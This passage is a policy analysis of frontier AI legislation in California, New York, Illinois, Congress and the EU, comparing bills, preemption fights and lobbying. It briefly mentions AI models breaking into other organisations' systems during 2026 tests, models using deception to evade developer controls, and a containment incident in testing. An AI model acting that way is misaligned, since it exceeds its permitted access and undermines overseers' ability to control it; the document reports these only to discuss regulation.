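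Hochul still left New York with a somewhat stricter law than California's. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must file a statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services before they develop or run a frontier model in the state, name their main owners, and pay a share of the office's costs. The office can fine them $1,000 a day for a missing or false statement, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. The final law has no whistleblower provisions.

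Hochul therefore got much the same result as Newsom by a different method. Newsom could not amend SB 1047, and the legislature had already adjourned when he vetoed it, which delayed legislation in California by a year. New York's practice let Hochul keep a weaker version of the bill.

### Illinois and the return of audits

In May 2026, the Illinois House passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, by 110 votes to 0, and the Senate passed it by 52 to 5 (Anintent, *Illinois SB 315 frontier AI audits*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. It goes further than the California and New York laws by requiring an annual audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

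The audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the Senate sent to the House, requires the auditor to have staff or contractors with expertise in frontier model safety. It bars the auditor from having a financial interest in the developer or taking a fee that depends on the result. The developer must show the auditor unredacted documents, but can insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises without taking copies. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

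The Illinois audits would check less than SB 1047's, which would have examined whether a developer had met its duty to take reasonable care. An Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the disclosure rules and with a framework that the developer wrote. A company with a vague framework could pass easily, although the published report might embarrass it.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, while trade groups warned about liability, unclear standards and effects on open-source work, according to Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier, partly because it wanted federal rules, and there were still no federal rules when it supported the Illinois bill. It most likely changed its mind because the bill requires large companies to do little that they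 had not already promised and adds no liability for catastrophes. Two other states also had similar laws by then, so an Illinois law would burden OpenAI less than the first such law would have.

California's SB 53 already requires an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates, in wording that goes back to SB 1047. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also describes this requirement as one that takes Illinois beyond California, which is incorrect.

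### The four measures compared

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing cost | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | As in California | As in California |
| Main duties | Reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk; shutdown capability; safety protocol; yearly audit | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on each new model | As in California, plus ownership statement and fees | As in California, plus statement and fee; framework and yearly audit from 2028 |
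| New liability for harm | Yes, to the state | No | No | No |
| Maximum penalty on developers | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| In force | Never | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

The Illinois penalties come from Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act* (2026). All three enacted laws shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours when someone's life is in imminent danger.

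All three laws kept SB 1047's computing threshold, although it was the feature Newsom criticised first. They also kept the published safety plan and compulsory incident reports. California and Illinois protect whistleblowers too, but only employees whose job is to manage the relevant risks, whereas SB 1047 would have covered every employee and many contractors. California's law kept the plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, and like SB 1047 made it conditional on money in the budget.

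California dropped independent audits and the 72-hour deadline from its law, but both reappeared elsewhere. New York also revived the idea of a specialised office funded by developers, which Wiener had given up in August 2024.

No state has revived SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, ban on releasing a dangerous model, shutdown requirement, checks on cloud customers or penalties that rise with the cost of the model. These provisions would have constrained what companies did or made them pay in proportion to their size. The provisions that states did revive mostly require companies to disclose what they do, and large developers already disclosed much of this voluntarily. Industry opposition explains this pattern better than doubts about whether states should regulate frontier AI.

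### The laws in practice

Only SB 53 is in force as of December 2026, and there is little public evidence about it. Incident reports and summaries of internal risks are confidential. California's Office of Emergency Services receives them and must start sending the legislature anonymised reports from 1 January 2027. From the same date, the attorney general must report on whistleblowers, and the state's technology department must recommend whether to change the definition of a frontier model.

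The first public dispute was over whether OpenAI had followed a framework that it had written and could revise. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the bill, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without the safeguards that the framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that it had followed the framework and that those safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods.

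SB 53's definition of an incident may prove a larger weakness. The law would not necessarily have required a report when models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests in 2026. A developer had to report a break-in only if it led to death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, or if the model used deception to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Under SB 1047's broader definition, unrequested autonomous behaviour or a critical failure of technical controls could count as an incident even if no one was hurt.

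New York's and Illinois's laws will add the shorter deadline from January 2027, but they use the same definition of an incident as California. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* expects the laws to reach effectively every major frontier developer, because each one has users in at least one of these states. If Congress or a federal agency creates an equivalent standard, developers could satisfy the incident-reporting rules by following it. Under the version that the Illinois Senate passed, a federal standard would qualify only if it included independent audits.

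## Unpassed AI bills in the US Congress, 2019–2026

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI, but Congress has not. The most important vote in Congress so far was on a proposal to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. The House approved it in May 2025 as part of a budget bill, and the Senate removed it that July by 99 votes to 1. The main proposals of 2026 combine federal duties for the largest developers with a narrower limit on state law. None has passed either chamber.

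### Early bills

In April 2019, Democratic senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act. It would have directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to make large companies assess the automated systems they used for sensitive decisions about people. For example, a large vendor of hiring software would have had to check its product for bias and address any it found. The sponsors reintroduced the bill in 2022, 2023 and 2025, but no committee voted on any version. Party control does not fully explain this, since Democrats controlled both chambers in 2022.

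In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. That September, the two senators published a short framework that would have required developers of models like GPT-4 to get a licence from an independent body. To keep the licence, developers would have had to test models before release and report incidents. The framework would also have let victims sue. The senators never turned the licensing plan into a bill.

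They later proposed parts of it separately. In 2025 Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let consumers sue developers who fail to take reasonable care, according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). Hawley and Blumenthal also have a bill that would make the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control.

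Congress did pass narrower AI laws in these years. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which coordinates federal research, became law in January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Neither law regulates how developers build or test models.

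### The ban on enforcing state AI laws

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending package. The ban covered laws regulating AI models, AI systems and automated decisions, with some exceptions, and put no federal rules in their place. The House passed the package by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said she had not known the ban was in it and would have voted no if she had, which would have defeated the package.

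The ban was in a tax bill because 41 senators can block an ordinary bill, while budget reconciliation, a procedure for taxes and spending, needs only a simple majority. But the Byrd Rule keeps provisions that have little to do with the budget out of reconciliation bills, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money. His committee's text of 5 June 2025 tied it to $500 million of new broadband funding, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

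The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, accepted this version. But according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*, opponents included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported that some Republican senators thought their own states had valuable AI laws, and some disliked putting popular internet grants at risk. Cruz had tied the ban to those grants only because he needed a link to the budget. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank that opposed the ban, also blamed vague wording that reached further than Cruz's team had publicly claimed.

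The ban was the top priority for large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, and White House technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios backed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

Cruz tried to win over Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican whose state had passed a 2024 law to protect musicians' voices from AI imitation. They agreed to cut the ban to five years and exempt some state laws, including those on child safety. But the exemptions did not cover laws that placed an undue burden on AI systems, so a company could still have challenged many of them. Blackburn abandoned the deal within a day. She told the Senate that it had failed to pass online privacy and other technology bills while the states had acted, according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls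 through*.

Blackburn then led the amendment to remove the ban, with the Democrat Maria Cantwell and the Republican Susan Collins. Senators adopted it soon after 4 a.m. on 1 July. Cruz voted to remove his own provision. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had just announced his retirement, cast the only vote to keep it, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported.

Opposition to the ban was narrower than the margin suggests. Once the compromise collapsed, the ban was going to lose, so its supporters had nothing to gain by voting to keep it. Republicans held 53 seats, and IAPP counted four Republican senators who had openly opposed the ban from the start. If those four had joined all 47 members of the Democratic caucus, the amendment to remove the ban would have passed by 51 to 49. If Blackburn had kept to the deal, the amendment might have failed on a tie. Industry lobbying had therefore brought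 the ban within about one vote of surviving, even though the ban offered opponents no federal protection in exchange for giving up the state laws.

### The defence bill and the executive order

Supporters tried again that autumn to ban state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. Trump endorsed the idea, and Sen. Markey's office released a letter urging Democrats to oppose the whole bill if it included the ban. Republican leaders left the ban out. According to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, the Senate majority leader, John Thune, called the measure controversial and said both sides were "kind of dug in". The article also described a $150 million lobbying fight between supporters and opponents of state AI laws.

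Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. This restriction was similar to the funding condition the Senate had removed five months earlier.

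An executive order cannot by itself override a state law. A court has to find that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or with a federal statute or regulation, and no federal AI statute existed for these laws to conflict with. The order's threat to funding may have discouraged some legislators, but New York's governor signed the RAISE Act within days and Illinois passed its law the following May.

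Axios' *Senate Dems fight back on Trump's AI order* (2025) reported that Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill to stop the administration from spending federal money on the order. That bill has not become law either. The order also called for a legislative proposal, and the White House published a framework for Congress in March 2026. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the framework would bar states from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon". States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety, and would control their own use of AI.

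### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more members from each party joined them. The draft was the first major federal proposal to combine preemption with safety duties similar to those in state law.

According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risk, protect their model weights and respond to safety incidents. The framework would also have to cover risks from a company's internal use of a model, including the risk that the model might evade oversight. The draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable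 and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage.

These duties resemble those in California's SB 53, but the draft allowed heavier fines, up to $1 million per day rather than $1 million per violation. The draft also required audits of the leading companies twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

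The bill would also have given a permanent legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) traced this part to an older bipartisan bill. Other parts dealt with AI education, fraud, whistleblowers and data centres' energy use. The sponsors may have hoped to win support from each older bill's backers, but a long bill also contains more provisions that people might oppose.

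In return, the draft would have preempted for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. State laws on how people use AI would have stayed in force. A document from Trahan's office listed the state laws that would be preempted, including a California law that requires developers to summarise their training data. It described the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", with state attorneys general helping to enforce the federal version.

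The reaction was mostly hostile. House Democrats' commission on AI rejected the draft the day it was released, saying it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, opposed the preemption clause, as did the American Civil Liberties Union and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI safety group. Ted Lieu, one of the commission's leaders, agreed with Trahan that the matter was urgent but told reporters that a bill needed consensus, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026).

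Republican leaders did not adopt the draft either. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, supported preemption but said he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee, not Obernolte, for a bill. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported opposition from industry as well as labour and civil society groups.

LawAI, a legal research institute, was more favourable. It called the draft the best federal attempt yet to govern frontier AI, but thought Congress should not pass it as written and wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. Those changes would have addressed many critics' objections, but would also have given companies less reason to support the bill.

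### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July the same two sponsors introduced the frontier safety part of the draft as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it.

According to Restrepo's (2026) article *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, written for the policy-tracking company Statt, the bill would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The state laws use the same threshold, but regulators could change the bill's. Duties would increase with the developer's size. Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework and report safety incidents, and state attorneys general could request the incident reports. The very largest would also have to hire independent verification organisations to examine their governance, monitoring and safeguards.

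A Commerce Department official would license these auditors and set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so a company could not pass its audit by promising very little, as it could in Illinois.

According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors wanted national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that the Obernolte–Trahan measure still included the three-year preemption. Separating the bill from the rest of the package had therefore shortened it without removing its most disputed clause.

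The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees, Energy and Commerce and Science, Space, and Technology. Four of its six sponsors sit on Energy and Commerce. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who had helped release the June draft, pressed for a committee vote in September. After an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, he also wanted to add rules to the bill on containing models during tests, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

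Passing a committee would not have guaranteed a vote by the whole House. In September, Broadband Breakfast, a telecommunications news site, counted 11 AI bills that had cleared committee but not reached the House floor. Speaker Mike Johnson, who largely controls which bills get there, said that month that AI companies could "self-police" and that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated.

### The Senate draft

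The Senate proposal was potentially much stricter. On 11 September Reuters reported that Thune, Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill to regulate the most advanced models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised the report, which relied mostly on unnamed Senate aides.

The bill would create a duty of care, requiring developers to aim to prevent catastrophic risks when designing their products. The government could also block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court. California's SB 1047 contained a similar duty and also prohibited unsafe releases, but it left developers to judge first whether their own models were safe.

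The negotiators had not settled the details of how this power would work, and were still debating how much power the government would have and who would run the tests. If government testers found that a new model could help someone design a biological weapon, the company might have to prove to a court that the model is safe, or the government might have to prove that it is dangerous. In the first case, the government could delay a release for months by objecting. In the second, it would need access to the model and expert staff before release. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

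The draft would also override state AI laws, but the senators had not published text showing which ones. A committee had approved an earlier AI bill by Thune and Klobuchar in the previous Congress, but Thune was unsure whether the new one would get "any traction". Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess to focus on child safety. John Barrasso, Thune's deputy in the leadership, did not expect a vote.

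Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, was not part of the talks and opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak. On 7 October she published her own six-point framework, which also contained no legislative text. Under it, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write safety standards, government and independent testers would continuously check models against them, and developers would report serious incidents, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

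Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, made a narrower proposal to require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. None of these proposals gained enough support to displace the others. Even members who wanted models tested disagreed about whether the Energy Department, the Commerce Department or private auditors should do it.

| | Moratorium (2025) | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act | Senate draft |
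|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal duties on developers | None | Safety framework and audits twice a year | Safety framework, incident reports, licensed auditors for the largest | Duty of care; government may block unsafe models |
| Effect on state laws | Ten-year ban on enforcement | Three-year preemption of laws on AI development | Three-year preemption of laws on AI development | Preemption, scope unpublished |
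| Main sponsors | Cruz | Obernolte and Trahan | Obernolte and Trahan | Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar |
| Furthest stage | Passed the House, struck out by the Senate | Discussion draft | Referred to two House committees | Private negotiations |

### Why preemption attracts and repels support

State laws already impose most of the duties in the House bills on large AI companies, or soon will. Only Congress can guarantee that other states will not add different or stricter rules. When the Senate voted in July 2025, the states had nearly 100 AI laws in force and were considering almost 1,000 more, according to Reason. A federal law without preemption would add another set of rules, so companies have little reason to lobby for it.

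Opponents see the same guarantee as the main drawback. Without preemption, states can exceed the standards in a federal law, but preemption can make those standards a maximum. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, made this argument against the June draft. His group prefers to work through states because they can respond faster than Congress.

To meet these objections, the 2026 drafts added federal duties, limited preemption to state laws on AI development and ended it after three years. But the line between development and use is hard to draw. A state could still regulate how an employer uses software to reject job applicants. A law requiring the software's vendor to test its training data for bias would be harder to classify, because it governs how the vendor builds the product but is meant to protect the applicants employers use it on. Companies would have good reason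 to argue in court that such a law regulated development.

The three-year limit also matters less than it seems. If the federal rules turned out to be weak, Congress would have to agree on better ones or let the states resume regulating. Opponents had little reason to expect better federal rules, given how few technology laws Congress had passed. Companies could use the three years to lobby for an extension.

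The dispute over preempting state AI laws does not follow party lines. Seventeen Republican governors opposed the proposed 2025 ban on such laws, while Trahan, a Democrat, accepted three years of preemption to get a bipartisan bill, so a bill can lose votes in either party over the issue. A bill that preempts state laws without imposing strong federal duties cannot get the 60 Senate votes that an ordinary bill usually needs, but companies and most Republicans will not support strong duties without preemption. A bill that combines the two should attract votes from both sides, but so far each side has found a reason to reject the combination.

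Trump also made a bill harder to enact because he wanted preemption but opposed most new federal duties. In September 2026 he called alarm about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He might have vetoed a duty of care even if the Senate negotiators had agreed on one.

### The White House Accord

The administration sought voluntary commitments instead of a statute. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order establishing voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. On 29 September he and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026).

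On 3 December the White House set deadlines for carrying it out. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The Accord is meant to bring in auditors a year before the Illinois requirement begins, and it needs no vote in Congress. The six companies it covers include the three that Reuters named in September as having the most advanced American models. But the auditors are due to start a month before the companies have minimum standards for them to check.

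The Accord is a poor substitute for a statute in other ways. A company that breaks a voluntary promise faces no set fine, and the Accord gives no regulator the power to stop a release. The FTC could treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice, but it would have to choose to bring a case. Amazon and Microsoft, which also build AI models, were not among the six companies in the December announcement. A later president could also let the Accord lapse.

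State law could make some of the promises binding. If a company writes its commitment to outside audits into the framework it publishes under California's SB 53, the state can fine it for breaking that commitment. The Accord cannot preempt state laws, so companies that want a single national standard still need Congress to pass one.

The Accord gives members who oppose regulation a reason to wait. Others see voluntary measures as a first step. Tillis wanted the industry to design its own rules and Congress to write some of them into law. Hawley welcomed the administration's informal testing but wanted a formal programme so that the testing would continue.

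### After the November elections

Democrats won control of both chambers in the November 2026 elections and will take over in January. The FRONTIER Act will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law before then. The Senate draft was never introduced, so its negotiators could keep the text, but Thune will lose control of the Senate's timetable and Cruz will lose control of the Commerce Committee.

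*Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (Claims Journal, 2026), a Reuters report, described the incoming majority's plans. Trahan intends to propose independent evaluation of leading models against safety standards, and a separate bill clarifying that companies can be liable when their AI systems cause harm. Chuck Schumer, who expects to lead the Senate, put the cost of electricity for data centres among his priorities. Abdul El-Sayed, a new senator from Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency to regulate AI, which would revive part of the Blumenthal–Hawley framework.

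Committee chairs will also be able to compel executives to testify, and Greg Casar, who leads the House's progressive Democrats, has already called for AI executives to testify under oath. Their testimony would help Democrats build a case for legislation, but Trump can veto whatever they pass. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) saw the threat of a veto as an opportunity for light regulation that addresses the main concerns.

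Democrats could avoid a direct confrontation by adding AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass. Republicans failed to add preemption to the 2025 defence bill, but the 2020 research law passed as part of a defence bill. Trump vetoed that bill over unrelated provisions, and Congress overrode him. An AI safety law would be far more contentious than a research programme. If Trump demands preemption in exchange for his signature, Democrats will face the choice that divided them over Trahan's draft in June.

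## Which explanations fit the cases

Each explanation has a case that seems to prove it. Canada's bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended, legal experts persuaded the EU to drop electronic personhood, and Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after investors campaigned against it. Comparing a measure that failed with a related one that passed is a harder test of these explanations.

### Failed measures and their successful relatives

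The data producer's right and the Data Act both dealt with machine data, such as the readings from a leased tractor. The Data Act was worse for manufacturers because it makes them hand data over. Siemens and SAP publicly objected to the draft in 2023, but it passed, so the burden on industry cannot explain why only the earlier idea failed. The two proposals differed much more in their legal concepts. The data producer's right would have been an exclusive right that bound everyone, and nobody could settle who should hold it. The Data Act puts its main duty on whichever company holds the readings, and EU law already imposed a similar duty on carmakers towards independent garages.

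Cost to industry also explains little about why the AI Liability Directive was abandoned, since the revised Product Liability Directive was stricter and still passed. Vagueness doesn't explain the different outcomes either, because both texts were vague in places. But the EU had regulated liability for defective products since 1985, while fault liability belonged to national law, and governments saw less reason to let the EU regulate it. The product rules also cover every product, so their supporters did not have to show that AI needed special rules.

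The AI Liability Directive also had few natural defenders. Cristina Frattone argued on Verfassungsblog that it would have helped victims more than companies, which would still have needed experts in each country's tort law. A company could therefore support common rules in principle and lose little when the directive was abandoned. The product rules also passed first, which hurt the directive's chances.

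In California, by contrast, Governor Newsom vetoed the bill with the familiar concept and signed the one with the new concept. SB 1047's duty of reasonable care is one of the oldest ideas in negligence law, while SB 53's "frontier AI framework" is a recent invention. Legislators voted for both bills in almost equal numbers. SB 53 cost developers less, but it also came a year later, after Newsom's experts had written their report. In New York, Governor Hochul commissioned no such report and did not wait a year, yet she removed the same kind of provision that Newsom had vetoed. That makes cost the better explanation in both states.

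### The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

Under any of the three explanations, the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models should have been abandoned, but they became law. The rules relied on a new legal concept, "systemic risk", and the industry lobbied against them. In November 2023, seven months before a parliamentary election, the EU's three largest economies tried to remove them.

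The Commission's 2021 proposal barely mentioned such models. It regulated AI systems according to their use, and suppliers of the underlying models only had to cooperate with the companies that built on them (Kutterer 2024, *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*). Slovenia, which chaired the Council in late 2021, explicitly excluded general-purpose AI. France, the next chair, included it and applied some of the high-risk duties to it. The Council's agreed position of 6 December 2022 avoided a clash between governments by leaving the details to a later Commission act. That position would have let a developer escape the duties by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms of use.

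OpenAI had released ChatGPT days earlier, and Parliament could respond because it had not yet settled its own position. According to *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, Parliament's two lead negotiators proposed in March 2023 to treat systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. Parliament adopted a milder position in June. Developers of these general-purpose models, also called foundation models, would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, but the models would not automatically count as high-risk.

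That autumn, negotiators moved towards tiered rules, with stricter duties for more powerful models. In a paper to officials, Google (2023) objected that a model's size or popularity does not predict its risk, and wanted rules only for models that companies put to high-risk uses. A year later, Newsom gave almost the same reasons for vetoing SB 1047.

On 10 November, France and Germany asked negotiators to withdraw the rules for foundation models, and Parliament's side ended the meeting early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to Axel Voss, told IAPP for *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* that he left the meeting thinking the whole Act had at most a 10% chance of passing. Five days later he put the chance at 50%.

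France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation" in a joint paper. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules* reported that developers would have followed a code of conduct and published technical data sheets on their models, with some leeway over penalties. The Commission responded with a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023).

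Negotiators met on 6 December, which Parliament's team treated as the last possible date, and spent the first 22 hours mainly on models. Agence Europe reported that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed. Every developer would have to document its model, follow EU copyright law and summarise its training data. The law would presume that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations posed a systemic risk. Its developer would also have to evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The codes that France, Germany and Italy had wanted in place of such duties became a way of complying with them.

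The Council got more of what it wanted on the second topic, policing. Parliament accepted exceptions to its ban on live facial recognition in public places, for example to prevent terrorist attacks. Parliament's negotiators had described the disputes as linked, so they probably made concessions on policing partly to keep the rules on models.

#### How the opposition collapsed

France kept trying to change or delay the text until the end of January 2024. France, Germany and Italy together represented almost half the EU's population and could have blocked the Act with a fourth country, but they did not find one in time. Bertuzzi (2024) reported that negotiators had already closed the operative articles to changes and that Belgium, which was then chairing the Council, asked governments to accept or reject the text as it stood.

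Germany gave way first. Its digital minister, Volker Wissing, had no support from his coalition partners. According to IAPP's *EU countries vote unanimously to approve AI Act*, he dropped his opposition after asking the Commission to clarify how the law treated AI in medical devices. Italy had no leading AI start-up to defend and was chairing the G7, where AI was a main topic, so it avoided a fight. France, Italy, Austria and Slovakia, which all had reservations, together have about 32% of the EU's population, less than the 35% they needed to block the law.

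The French government was also divided. Its economy ministry opposed the deal, but the culture ministry wanted the copyright rules and the interior ministry liked the exceptions for police. All 27 ambassadors approved the Act on 2 February. France had obtained regular updates to the computing threshold and a reference to business secrecy in a recital, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*. Open Future considered this a retreat in *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024), since France had wanted a higher threshold and narrower copyright disclosure.

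#### Why the rules survived

In the EU, opponents of the model rules could not vote on them alone. To remove them, governments had to reject the whole law, which most of them wanted and which the EU had advertised as the world's first of its kind. In the US Senate, by contrast, one amendment removed the ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, which then passed. Bundling hurt Canada's AI act, but that act was tied to disputed privacy legislation, and the committee studying it had no comparable deadline.

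The threshold also reduced the number of companies with a reason to keep fighting. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) noted that GPT-4 was then the only model above it. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the French and German start-ups whose interests their governments had cited, fell below it. Mistral's Arthur Mensch called the final version "perfectly manageable for us".

Finally, Parliament was united and had voted on a position, whereas it never had one on the AI Liability Directive. France and Italy opposed both measures, but with Parliament divided over liability, they could defeat the directive by not negotiating.

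Corporate Europe Observatory reads the same events as a victory for industry. It objects that negotiators deleted most of the binding duties Parliament had proposed and kept little more than transparency rules for most models. It attributes this mainly to the two start-ups, Aleph Alpha and Mistral, which had far better access than their size would suggest. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries in six months, and Mistral's main lobbyist was a former French digital minister.

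That is a fair account of what the rules lost, but it does not show that lobbying decided whether there would be rules, because the three governments' request to replace them with codes failed. The Commission can now enforce the surviving duties. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

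### What lobbying achieved

Industry influence does not fully explain why these laws are abandoned, because companies have often failed to get the laws they wanted. Microsoft and Meta wanted the ban on state AI laws, but the Senate removed it. British ministers twice gave up a copyright exception that AI developers had sought for years. The data producer's right is weaker evidence, because much of German industry did not want it.

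Laws such as SB 53 and the Illinois act passed with developers' support. This complicates the explanation but does not refute it, because neither law added liability for catastrophes.

Companies have been much better at removing provisions than at passing bills, partly because of procedure. A governor's veto or a few reluctant governments can stop a measure, while a new law needs nearly everyone's consent. The same obstacles defeated bills that companies wanted.

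For example, Microsoft asked EU governments in 2023 to delete references to independent experts from the AI Act's rules for models, and the US government suggested that experts need only be "sufficiently" independent. The final text requires developers to evaluate the most powerful models but not to hire outsiders to do it. Among the American state laws, only the Illinois act requires outside audits.

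#### Research on influence

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry comes to dominate the people who are supposed to regulate it. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on how this might happen with AI in the United States. The experts worried mostly about weak or missing regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers consider, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. Agenda-setting is hard to test against the cases here because a proposal that companies kept off the agenda leaves no bill or vote. The interviews are also evidence only of what experts believe about influence.

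*Byte by byte* counted 97 meetings on AI reported by senior Commission officials in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Industry's share of such meetings in Parliament rose from 56% in 2019–2022 to two-thirds in 2023. Most of Parliament's meetings took place before the June vote, but members still adopted stricter model rules than the Council had. The lobbying may explain why they dropped the high-risk label first. The meetings gave companies a chance to shape the text, but the figures cannot show how much the text changed as a result.

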